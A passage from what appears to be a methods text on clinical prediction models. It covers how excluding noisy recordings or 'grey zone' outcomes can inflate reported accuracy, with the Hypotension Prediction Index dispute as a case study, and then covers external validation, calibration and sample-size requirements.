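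Excluding episodes makes the results less precise but does not bias them if the exclusions are unrelated to the outcome and to how hard an episode is to classify. An example is a technician accidentally deleting every fourth file. Losing a larger share of episodes from one group than from the other does not in itself bias sensitivity or specificity, because each measure uses only one group. It does suggest that something about the condition is spoiling the recordings, although with only 48 patients, a gap between 30% and 20% could also be chance.

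Discarding recordings with artefacts carries the greatest risk of bias when the event itself causes movement. A convulsion shakes the electrodes, and a patient who is short of breath keeps shifting in bed. If the most severe events are discarded because they spoil their own recordings, the algorithm learns mostly from mild ones. The study will then overestimate the model's performance if the severe events would have been hard to detect through the noise, and underestimate it if they would have been easy to detect.

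Keeping the noisy episodes is also risky, because if cases move more than controls, a model can score well by detecting movement. This is legitimate if new patients with the condition move in the same way, but not if the cases moved more only because the team recorded them for longer or in less comfortable beds.

### Losses in the intracranial-pressure study

Of the 112 children whom Ackerman's team identified, only 24 had adequate data, and all 21 pressure events came from nine of those 24. Some of the exclusions could well be related to the outcome. Some data were incomplete because a child had left the unit, and doctors may send a child for a scan or an operation because the child is getting worse. A reader would need to know how many of the excluded children had dangerous rises in pressure to judge the effect.

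An intensive-care doctor checked every record by hand, and the researchers dropped those with substantial artefacts or more than 10% missing data. An algorithm then cleaned the remaining records by removing any systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) that was more than two standard deviations above the first reading in a five-minute block, and any that changed by more than 30% within a minute. It filled each gap with the last acceptable value.

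A rule like this could remove real information, because blood pressure can surge before the pressure in the skull rises. The algorithm replaced an average of 2.8 minutes per four-hour record both before events and in control periods, which is reassuring. This comparison does not cover the records and children the researchers had already dropped.

The algorithm also used the standard deviation of the whole four-hour record, including the last half hour before the event. A monitor predicting the event 30 minutes ahead would not have those readings yet. The effect is probably small, but the cleaning would have to work differently at the bedside. Ackerman and colleagues say that any version used there would need automatic artefact removal.

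### Testing a model with the artefacts left in

Researchers can measure the effect of artefacts by running the model on data they would normally discard. Pham, Keijzer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma*, using EEGs from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest to predict which of them would have a good neurological outcome after six months.

One algorithm picked the five minutes with the fewest artefacts in each hour. A second rejected any of these five-minute epochs in which more than six channels had muscle activity, very high amplitudes or a flat signal. It rejected 5,430 of 32,391 epochs, or 17%, even though the first algorithm had already chosen the cleanest part of each hour. This excluded eight of the 929 patients from the study.

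Pham and colleagues compared a logistic regression with two features, a random forest with nine, and a neural network that used the raw signal. They retested all three with artefact rejection switched off, with artificial noise added, and with up to three channels replaced by flat lines. The neural network's AUC fell least every time. The researchers explain that the other two models average each feature over all channels, so one bad channel distorts the average, whereas the network can learn to ignore it. Its training data may also have helped, because the researchers removed bad channels for the other two models but left them in for the network.

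The best model can therefore depend on how noisy a hospital's recordings are. With artefact rejection on, the two simpler models had AUCs of 0.95 at 12 hours after cardiac arrest in patients from three other hospitals, compared with 0.90 for the network. Only 62 of those 208 patients had a usable epoch at that time, partly because monitoring cannot always start early.

Whether data are missing can also depend on the outcome in such a study. Recording stopped when a patient woke or died, so the later epochs came only from patients who had done neither. Pham and colleagues assume that patients with milder brain injuries are more easily roused. If so, these patients probably also produce more muscle activity, which may have led the algorithm to reject more epochs from those who went on to recover.

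After a convulsive seizure, the brain's electrical activity can almost disappear for a while, and a long suppression is associated with a higher risk of sudden death. *Detection of Postictal Generalized Electroencephalogram Suppression* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2020) tested a program at several levels of artefact. The program looks for the first slow wave, which marks the end of the suppression. Breathing and movement after a convulsion make this difficult because they produce large waves that do not come from the brain.

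An expert graded 116 recordings from 84 patients by how much artefact they contained. Li and colleagues cross-validated the program on the clean recordings alone, then again as they added the noisier ones.

| Recordings included | Number | End of suppression found within 5 seconds | Average error | One-second segments classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact-free | 27 | 95% | 2.4 seconds | 94% |
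| Artefact-free and mild | 58 | 81% | 4.3 seconds | 94% |
| All except severe | 83 | 73% | 7.5 seconds | 94% |
| All | 116 | 68% | 7.8 seconds | 92% |

The bottom row includes the 27 clean recordings, so it makes the noisy ones look easier than they were. If the program did equally well on the cleaner recordings each time, it found the end of the suppression within five seconds in only about 55% of the recordings with severe artefacts. A team that kept only artefact-free recordings would have discarded 77% of the data and reported a 95% success rate.

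The last column barely changes, because most seconds in a recording are easy to classify. Li and colleagues give an example in which the program classifies 29 of 30 seconds correctly but places the end of the suppression 15 seconds from its true position. The apparent effect of artefacts can therefore depend on how performance is measured.

### How the Hypotension Prediction Index chose its data

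Excluding unclear outcomes can distort a model's evaluation even when the signals are good and the study is large. This is the central issue in a dispute over the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program from Edwards Lifesciences that analyses the shape of the blood-pressure wave and warns anaesthetists when hypotension is likely. Its developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over the heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The index runs from 0 to 100, and the monitor sounds an alarm at 85.

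The developers examined 3,022 features and more than 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23 for the final model. In 2018 they reported that the model predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.95 in external validation.

For each event, the developers used the reading taken 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension began, whatever the pressure was at that moment. For each non-event, they used the middle reading of a 30-minute period that was at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension and in which every reading was above 75 mmHg.

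This rule left out a "grey zone" of outcomes between 65 and 75 mmHg. It also restricted the model's inputs, because the middle reading of a non-event had to be above 75 as well. A reading of 70 mmHg could not count as a non-event, even if the patient's pressure then recovered to 80. In the selected data, hypotension therefore followed every reading below 75.

### Enevoldsen and Vistisen's objection

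In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) write that the published curve of sensitivity against specificity made them suspicious. At one threshold, the index seemed to detect more than 60% of events with almost no false alarms (a specificity of about 100%). They doubted that anyone could predict hypotension with such certainty.

They explained that a much simpler rule, predicting hypotension whenever the current pressure is below 75, would also have a specificity of 100% in these data. They compared this to removing everyone younger than 60 from the non-events, which would let a model predict hypotension for every patient in that age group and never be wrong.

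Discarding readings can raise an alarm's measured specificity without improving the alarm. Suppose 100 readings come before hypotension, 70 of them below 75 mmHg, and another 100 do not, 30 of them below 75 mmHg. An alarm that sounds below 75 mmHg has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 70%. If the researchers delete the 30 low readings from the second group, specificity rises to 70/70, or 100%, and sensitivity stays the same.

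Enevoldsen and Vistisen demonstrated this with a simulation. They drew pressures from two bell curves, with a lower average before hypotension, and then deleted every non-event below 75. The AUC of current pressure rose from 0.75 to 0.93, and the ROC curve became lopsided like the published one. They did not intend the simulated pressures to be realistic.

The selection may have harmed the model as well as its evaluation. Below 75 mmHg, pressure alone predicted the outcome perfectly in the training data, so other features of the wave could not improve an algorithm's predictions there. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore expected the index to be little more than a transformation of the current pressure. They could not check this directly because the algorithm is proprietary.

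They also examined eight later validation studies. Three had used the same selection method, and three more reported similarly lopsided curves without explaining how they had chosen non-events. Two had looked forward from alarms but did not fully describe how they paired predictions with outcomes. One study used two of these methods. The remaining study avoided the problem and found an AUC of 0.77, though it had only 77 events.

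Only one of the eight compared the index with current pressure. It found that the index performed better, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.81, but described its data too briefly to show whether the comparison was fair. The original paper had compared the index with the recent change in pressure, which is a poor predictor.

Researchers could run Enevoldsen and Vistisen's proposed test and still exclude outcomes in the grey zone. They could require a non-event to end with a pressure above 75, as long as they set no limit on the pressure 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier. The index and the current pressure would then have to predict the same events from the same moments. However, this exclusion still hides some false alarms, because an alarm followed by a pressure of 68 counts neither for nor against the index.

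### The reply from the index's developers

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) answered in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* with data from nine earlier studies, covering 2,022 patients and more than four million readings taken 20 seconds apart. Five of the 14 authors were employees of Edwards Lifesciences by the time the paper appeared, and several others had received fees or research funding from the company.

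They first repeated the original method. They then took every reading outside hypotension, except those with unreliable signals or presumed treatment, and checked whether hypotension followed within 5, 10 or 15 minutes. The main results come from the 1,210 patients with a catheter in an artery.

| AUC for predicting hypotension | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, original method | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
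| Index, forward method | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Current blood pressure, forward method | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.932 |

In the 812 patients monitored with a finger cuff instead of a catheter, the index's five-minute AUC fell from 0.950 to 0.917. Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately whichever method researchers use.

The AUC fell much less than in the simulation, but the reported specificity at five minutes fell from 95% to 84% with almost the same sensitivity, so the share of non-events with a false alarm roughly tripled, from 5% to 16%. The forward method's task is also probably easier, because it accepts hypotension at any time in the next five minutes, whereas the original method tests a reading taken exactly five minutes before hypotension. The fall in performance may therefore understate the effect of the original selection.

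The bottom row of the table shows a more serious problem for the index. Current pressure, which every such monitor already displays, predicted hypotension about as well as the index did. The confidence intervals overlap, so the data do not show that pressure is better, but they also give no sign that the index is better.

Davies and colleagues argue that the index does more than reproduce the pressure. None of its 23 features is the mean, systolic or diastolic pressure, and at a pressure of 75 mmHg the index ranged from 7 to 98. Pressure accounted for 77% of the variation in the index. The two therefore differ, but the remaining variation is useful only if it improves predictions, and the AUCs suggest that it adds little. However, a separate analysis counted how many predictions from pressure the index corrected and how many it made wrong, and this favoured the index by 7.6% when both kinds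 of error had equal weight.

They also argue that the high AUC for pressure is a statistical artefact of using a variable to predict itself. For example, heart rate predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether heart rate would be below 50 ten minutes later. Pressure has to pass through 70 and 67 to reach 60, so a low reading comes before a lower one. That explains why pressure predicts well, but it does not make the prediction less useful to an anaesthetist.

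Their warning about overtreatment is more convincing. Hypotension followed within 15 minutes of only 18% of readings of 72 mmHg, so a doctor who treated every such reading would give many patients drugs they did not need. But researchers have to compare the index's false alarms with those of a pressure alarm to show that the index avoids this.

Davies and colleagues defend the grey zone by pointing out that doctors often cannot draw a sharp line between health and disease, and that studies disagree about where between 65 and 75 mmHg harm begins. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out borderline outcomes, but it does not justify restricting the pressure at the moment of prediction, which Enevoldsen and Vistisen mainly objected to.

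### Excluding patients whom doctors have treated

The forward method needed its own exclusion rule because a correct alarm looks false if a doctor responds with a drug that prevents hypotension. Davies and colleagues had no treatment records, so they assumed a treatment whenever a pressure below 75 mmHg rose by more than 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or 8 mmHg in two minutes, and excluded those periods. The rule can also remove periods when patients recovered without treatment and the alarm really was false. The results were similar without the rule.

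Such choices can matter a lot with other models and measures. *Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension* tested them on data from heart surgery, using average precision, a summary of positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Removing periods in which treatment had probably changed the outcome raised average precision from 0.47 to 0.54. Including moments when hypotension had already begun raised it from 0.47 to 0.80, although an early warning is of little use by then.

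### Later comparisons with blood pressure

Independent data soon supported the finding that current pressure predicts hypotension about as well as the index. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, studied 100 surgical patients and found five-minute AUCs of 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for current pressure. A pressure alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. About a third of alarms preceded hypotension, both for the index and for a pressure threshold of 72 mmHg.

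In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) examined the alarms as doctors would see them, using data from 91 patients with 448 hypotensive events. The monitor sounds an alarm as soon as the index reaches 85, but shows a pop-up warning only if it stays there for 40 seconds. An ordinary pressure alarm has no such delay, so the researchers also tested a pressure alarm with such a delay.

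| Alarm | Alarms followed by hypotension | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85, immediate | 31% | 2.4 minutes |
| Pressure below 72, immediate | 27% | 2.2 minutes |
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds | 56% | 2.6 minutes |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | 50% | About the same as the index |

The index's pop-up warning was right about twice as often as an ordinary pressure alarm, but most of that advantage came from the 40-second delay. Rellum and colleagues still see a reason to use the index, because current monitors do not offer a delayed pressure alarm and nobody has tested one in a trial. Three of these researchers had signed Davies's reply, so this result did not come only from the index's critics.

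In *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025), Michard, Mulder and colleagues review four comparisons and describe the AUCs for the index and pressure as virtually identical. They estimate that between one-third and two-thirds of the index's alarms are false. The estimate is uncertain because a correct alarm looks false when treatment prevents the hypotension. In a study that hid the index from doctors, hypotension followed 62% of alarms.

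In *Towards reliable prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, Chaari, Winski and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on pressure waves and kept outcomes between 65 and 75 mmHg in the data. The network performed only slightly better than a simple pressure threshold. Its AUC was 0.64 in a Swedish dataset, against 0.62 for the threshold, and 0.80 and 0.81 in two groups of Korean patients, against 0.78 and 0.80.

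Hypotension was harder to predict in the Swedish data because pressures before it were closer to those at other times. When Chaari and colleagues resampled all three datasets so that the average gap between these pressures was about 5 mmHg, the network's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.73 in each. Much of the apparent difference in performance between hospitals therefore came from differences in this gap. An exclusion rule that widens the gap will raise the AUC of almost any model that uses pressure.

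There is strong evidence that the original selection inflated the index's reported performance, since the effect appears even in the developers' own reanalysis. It is less certain that the selection also damaged the model. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, still say only that it may have forced the algorithm to learn almost exclusively from pressure. Testing this would require retraining the algorithm on unrestricted data.

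According to Michard's review, a meta-analysis of twelve studies found that care guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index may reduce hypotension, but a simple pressure alarm might do the same. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index*, a trial in abdominal surgery, the index made no significant difference to kidney injury or overall complications. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, by Mulder, Florax and colleagues, describes a trial that randomises 142 patients to an index alarm or a pressure alarm at 72 mmHg, which should compare the two more directly.

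The team in the constructed example could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose heart rate is one of its 60 features, and the team accepts a control episode only if the heart rate stays below 80, to make sure the control is well. Every episode with a heart rate of 80 or more would then come from a case. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the team would have applied the rule to every fold.

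### What makes an exclusion rule defensible

The team should set the rule for discarding episodes before it sees any results, because trying several noise limits and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy is a form of leakage.

The rule must also not depend on the outcome. Anyone who inspects the signals should not know which patients are cases, and the same limits should apply to both groups. The Hypotension Prediction Index violated this condition because its non-events had to meet a pressure limit that its events did not. Blinding does not guarantee equal losses, because a program without access to the diagnosis will still reject more episodes from cases if cases move more.

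An automatic rule is easier to keep blind and to repeat than manual removal. However, *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* describes manual removal as the current best practice and notes that it is too slow for use during patient care. The review found no standard automatic method among 73 publications. One automatic algorithm for preterm infants found 94% of artefacts but also rejected about a fifth of the valid readings (specificity 80%). The team should therefore test its artefact detector as carefully as its predictive model.

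A rule for discarding episodes in a study also has to work when doctors use the model. Chaari and colleagues kept only patients with a clean pressure signal for at least 90% of the operation, which removed 7% to 9% of each group. A monitor cannot apply that rule during an operation, because the percentage is only known once the operation is over. The team in the constructed example would also have to decide what its device does with an unreadable episode, such as asking for a new recording or alerting a nurse.

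Finally, the team should report how many patients and episodes it discarded, separately for cases and controls. In the constructed study, it discarded 60 of 200 case episodes, 40 of 200 control episodes and no patients. The team can also report the possible range of the model's sensitivity for all 200 case episodes, from 60% if it would have missed all 60 discarded episodes to 90% if it would have detected them all.

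## External validation: testing the finished model on other patients

Every test of the constructed model so far has used the same 48 patients. One team recruited and matched them, and recorded and cleaned their data, by one set of rules. External validation means testing the finished model on patients from another place, time or study. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that researchers must apply the model as originally specified, without refitting it. In the constructed example, a new team would have to keep the original feature definitions, weights, artefact detector and threshold. If it moved the threshold to suit its own patients, it would be measuring the sensitivity and specificity of a different rule.

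### Which tests count as external

| Test | Test patients | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | A random share of the original patients | Overfitting |
| Temporal validation | Later patients at the same site | Overfitting, changes over time |
| Internal-external validation | Each original site in turn | Overfitting, differences between the original sites |
| Validation at a new site | Patients from a site that supplied no training data | Overfitting, differences between old and new sites |

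Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, reject the common practice of calling the held-out part of a random split "independent", because both parts come from the same dataset. The held-out patients attended the same hospital as the patients used to build the model, and the same staff recorded their data on the same devices.

A later cohort from the same hospital may be only a slightly harder test. For *Validation of a Machine-Learning Clinical Decision Aid for the Differential Diagnosis*, Wardrope, Ferrar and colleagues (2025) recruited 178 people who had come to one hospital after losing consciousness. They trained a model on the first 100 and tested it on the last 78, which they call external validation. All 178 joined the study within eleven months, filled in the same questionnaire and received their final diagnoses from the same two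 experts, so the test shows little about how the model would do at another hospital.

Internal-external validation suits studies with several sites. Researchers train the model on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat until every site has been the test site once. They can then train the final model on all sites. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, developed with data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the United Kingdom. The AUC in the left-out region was always between 0.75 and 0.77.

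This method requires many patients at each site. If the team in the constructed example had recruited six matched pairs at each of four hospitals, the AUC for a single hospital would be uncertain by about 0.26 in either direction.

Collins and colleagues recommend internal-external validation over setting one site aside during development, because it tests the model at every site and uses every patient's data. They also criticise journals that refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. They think this requirement encourages teams to add one that is too small or uses whatever patients are convenient.

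### Why performance changes at a new site

A model's AUC can fall at a new hospital partly because overfitting or leakage inflated the original figure. That part of the drop would also appear in a test on new patients from the original hospital. The rest comes from real differences between the sites.

One such difference is the mix of patients. A model separates patients more easily when they vary widely in risk, so its AUC tends to fall in a more uniform group. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, and the models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. At the other centres, 10% had one, and the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The positive predictive value and the correct risks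 also change with how common the condition is, as explained in the section on matching.

Devices differ too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to detect hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays. Its AUC on randomly held-out patients was 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they also matched on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, close to chance.

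The first drop, from 0.78 to 0.67, is not necessarily a flaw, since age and falls are legitimate predictors of a fracture. The second drop is more worrying because a new hospital may have different scanners and habits in ordering X-rays. The random split could not reveal this problem because the same scanners produced the images in both the training and test sets.

A more precise measuring device can also make predictions worse. An algorithm trained on noisy measurements gives them limited weight, and that weight may be wrong for more precise measurements.

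Finally, hospitals may define the outcome differently. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. Bašković and Pogorelić (2026), in *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, found that some studies of appendicitis in children define the disease by examining the removed tissue, others by its appearance during surgery or by discharge codes. A model trained on one definition can seem to fail at a hospital that uses another, even if its predictions are just as good there.

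### When the AUC holds but the risks are wrong

Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay steady while the predicted risks become wrong. This happened with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

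Calibration errors affect treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart-disease risk that another team had tested on two million people in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The Framingham model overestimated risk, but its AUC was 0.776, so a comparison on AUC alone would slightly favor it. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using Framingham.

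Recalibration corrects the risks without changing the rest of the model:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The researchers estimate a and b from patients at the new site. Changing a raises or lowers all the risks, and changing b, the calibration slope, alters their spread. Suppose the constructed model's risks were right on average but too extreme, with a = 0 and b = 0.5. Recalibration would change a predicted risk of 90% to 75% and one of 10% to 25%. It cannot fix poor ranking, because a positive b leaves the patients' order unchanged.

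A model's predictions can be right on average and still be wrong for some patients. Riley, Archer and colleagues took a model developed on 2,188 patients to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, and tested it on 38,642 others. The AUC was 0.81, and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But the calibration slope was 0.72, and the model overestimated the risk for patients it placed above 20%.

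A team also can't guess the correction from the frequency of the disease alone. The 2019 calibration paper describes a model of blocked heart arteries from centres where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, the model's predicted risks were too high, even though more patients there (44%) had the disease. The researchers improved the calibration by re-estimating the model's weights, which was reasonable with 4,888 patients. Doing the same with a few dozen patients would bring back the overfitting that the original team had to deal with.

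### Why another 48 patients settle little

Suppose a second team tests the finished model on 24 new cases and 24 new controls and gets an AUC of 0.70. The 95% interval, by Hanley and McNeil's formula, runs from 0.55 to 0.85, so the model could be nearly useless or better than the first study suggested.

Some researchers declare a model validated if the new confidence interval includes the original AUC. Van Calster and colleagues say that such criteria have no scientific basis. This one is easiest to meet in studies too small to be informative, because their confidence intervals are wide. If the constructed model's true AUC at the new site were 0.65, a test on 48 patients would still produce an interval that included the original 0.80 about half the time. With 150 cases and 150 controls, this would almost never happen.

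The figure of 150 comes from the same formula. To estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within 0.05, the standard error must be 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255. With n cases and n controls, the squared standard error is about 0.098/n, so

n = 0.098 / 0.0255² ≈ 150

A common rule is to validate a model on at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples drawn repeatedly from a large dataset, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more (*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*). With 100 patients in each group, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06.

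Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point. Precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary, and calibration usually needs more patients than the AUC does. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, assuming the model was perfectly calibrated. Across studies, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0 to 30% for patients with predicted risks below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%.

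Under their newer method, researchers choose how narrow each confidence interval should be, calculate the sample size needed for each measure, and use the largest. The table gives their results for the COVID-19 model and approximate figures for the constructed one, assuming that it is well calibrated, that half the patients are cases, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Width of 95% interval | COVID-19 model, AUC 0.77 | Constructed model, AUC 0.80 |
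|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.10 | 347 patients | 300 patients |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.22 | 423 patients | 320 patients |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 patients | 850 patients |

With 48 patients, the interval for the constructed model's calibration slope would run from about 0.4 to 1.6 even if the true slope were 1. A second study of this size therefore could not show whether the predicted risks needed correcting.

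The required number rises steeply when the condition is rare. For the ratio of observed to predicted events, the formula is

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the share of patients with the event and SE is the target standard error of the ratio's logarithm. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, used this method to plan a future validation with an interval 0.2 wide. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, *P-POSSUM Falls Short* gives a requirement of 385 patients if half have the event and 18,839 if 2% do. Even the simpler rule of 100 events would take 5,000 patients at 2%.

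The number of features does not appear in any of these formulas. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (February 2026) explains that the model's complexity is irrelevant because a validation study does not have to estimate how the predictors relate to the outcome. Using 60 features instead of two greatly increases the number of patients needed to develop a model, but does not increase the number needed to test the finished model.

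### How large the drop is

One of the broadest comparisons covers 104 models of cardiovascular disease. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the models' median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in external data. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the models lost almost half of their advantage over guessing. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the external median was 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the external patients being more alike than the development patients were. Many of the external patients had taken part in clinical trials, which tend to have strict entry criteria.

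Research on schizophrenia shows more clearly where models lose accuracy. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients would have only mild symptoms after four weeks. The trials recorded similar information and used the same symptom scale, and 1,513 patients had the necessary data. The researchers trained a penalised regression with 217 predictors and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

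| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the training patients | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| On a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 2 of 5 |

The model scored 72% on its training data, 60% in cross-validation and 54% on the external patients. Cross-validation removed 12 of the 18 points between the training and external scores, but its estimate was still six points too high. Those six points were most of its 10-point margin over the chance level of 50%. The 60% may itself be a little too high, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 combinations of penalties and to produce the score.

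Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, that the data may have lacked the most useful predictors, or that outcomes may depend on details of each trial, such as how patients were recruited and treated. They found little evidence that predictions carried over well even between the most similar trials.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer another explanation, which is that there were too many useless predictors. They pooled the patients from 18 trials in the same archive before dividing them into training and test sets, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 predictors, the penalised regression had a balanced accuracy of 58%. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, it fell to 54%, the same as in Chekroud's external tests. A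 random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53% when they added 104 such columns.

They then combined five algorithms using only the 33 predictors. This model reached 63% on held-out patients and 68% on three trials not used for training or tuning. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the results were within the range expected by chance.

This is good evidence that overfitting alone could have produced Chekroud's external results, but it does not show that differences between trials are harmless. The 33 predictors may also have performed better because they had already shown promise in earlier and preliminary analyses. A balanced accuracy of 63% to 68% is modest for a model trained on more than 4,000 patients.

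Performance does not always drop on other patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) describes models trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. The models predicted remission after three months with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% in cross-validation and 64% to 66% when the researchers tested each model on the other group. The cross-validation results were modest, so overfitting may have inflated them less.

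Chen (2026) found a more typical pattern with a model trained on 861 breast cancer patients to predict survival without a recurrence after surgery. Its five-year AUC was 0.840 on those patients, 0.822 on 370 others from the same institution and 0.762 on 304 patients from a public database. Less than a quarter of the total fall appeared in the internal test. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the model's external C-index, a related measure, runs from 0.654 to 0.843.

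Published results probably understate the usual drop in performance. Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly publish favourable external validations, and point out that a model's developers have little reason to publicise a failure.

### How a second study can confirm the first one's mistake

External validation can reveal only the effects of differences between the two groups of patients. If both studies select their patients in the same misleading way, the second will tend to repeat the first's error.

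Suppose the model leaves 75% of healthy volunteers unflagged but only 45% of people with a similar-looking illness. In a clinic that sees equal numbers of both, its specificity is 60%. A second team that tests the model on 24 healthy controls should expect to find 75% again. Testing 2,400 healthy controls would give a 95% interval of about 73% to 77%, which is precise but still too high for the clinic. A second study can also repeat the first one's bias if both discard recordings with artefacts, or if both record cases in intensive care and controls in an outpatient clinic. The Hypotension Prediction Index passed several validations that had repeated its original selection of data.

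Wardrope's team found a similar problem with their earlier model, which used a questionnaire to distinguish fainting, epilepsy and dissociative seizures (attacks with a psychological cause). They had trained it on patients with well-established diagnoses, and it classified 74 of 86 patients (86%) correctly in a separate sample. But doctors would need the model most when a patient first arrives, before a firm diagnosis. Among the 178 patients in the new study, it classified only 76% correctly.

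Even that figure makes the model look better than it is, because fainting was the final diagnosis for 134 of the 178 patients. Diagnosing fainting in everyone would have been right 75% of the time. The newly trained model classified 81% of its 78 test patients correctly, but correctly ruled out fainting in only eight of the 20 who had another condition. Wardrope and colleagues conclude that it is not accurate enough for routine care.

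Bašković and Pogorelić describe an appendicitis model with an AUC of about 0.996 in an external cohort, and they regard figures this high as more often a warning sign than a success. They explain that almost any test looks accurate when most of the patients have advanced disease. The patients who are hard to diagnose are those with unclear symptoms.

A second study of the constructed model should therefore, unlike the first, recruit consecutive patients for whom a doctor would want the test, without matching them, and count unreadable recordings in the results. Riley and colleagues likewise say that the entry criteria should match the population and setting in which doctors would use the model. If the AUC then fell, the researchers would not know at first whether the new controls, the noisier recordings or the original overfitting had caused the drop. They could learn more by also reporting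 results for the patients who would have met the first study's criteria.

### Why no model is validated for good

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a good result in even a well-designed external validation does not guarantee a good result elsewhere or later, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. A successful model's predictions can also become less accurate in use, because doctors who act on its warnings prevent some of the events it predicted.

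The performance of a model that predicts death from COVID-19 varied when researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected at a new site, was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89. The model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur at one new hospital, and only about half as many as occur at another.

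The AUC of the COVID-19 model tested across nine British regions varied far less, from 0.75 to 0.77. The comparison is loose because the two models predict different outcomes. The regions also shared a health system and a study, and each supplied thousands of patients, which may help explain the smaller variation. Consistent results across similar sites suggest that the model would perform similarly at other sites of that kind, but they are weaker evidence about hospitals in another country.

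Van Calster and colleagues argue that because no model is ever validated, researchers should spend less effort on new models and more on repeatedly testing promising ones. They want each model tested locally before a hospital adopts it and checked regularly afterwards. Each good result in a new setting makes success in the next one more likely, though never certain.

For a first study of 48 patients, "validated" is therefore the wrong word, even if a second small study agrees. The team can do more good by publishing the full model, its code and its measurement protocol, so that others can test exactly the same model. The team could also choose not to develop a model, which the 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues calls reasonable when the dataset is small. It could still report which features differed between the groups.

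### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

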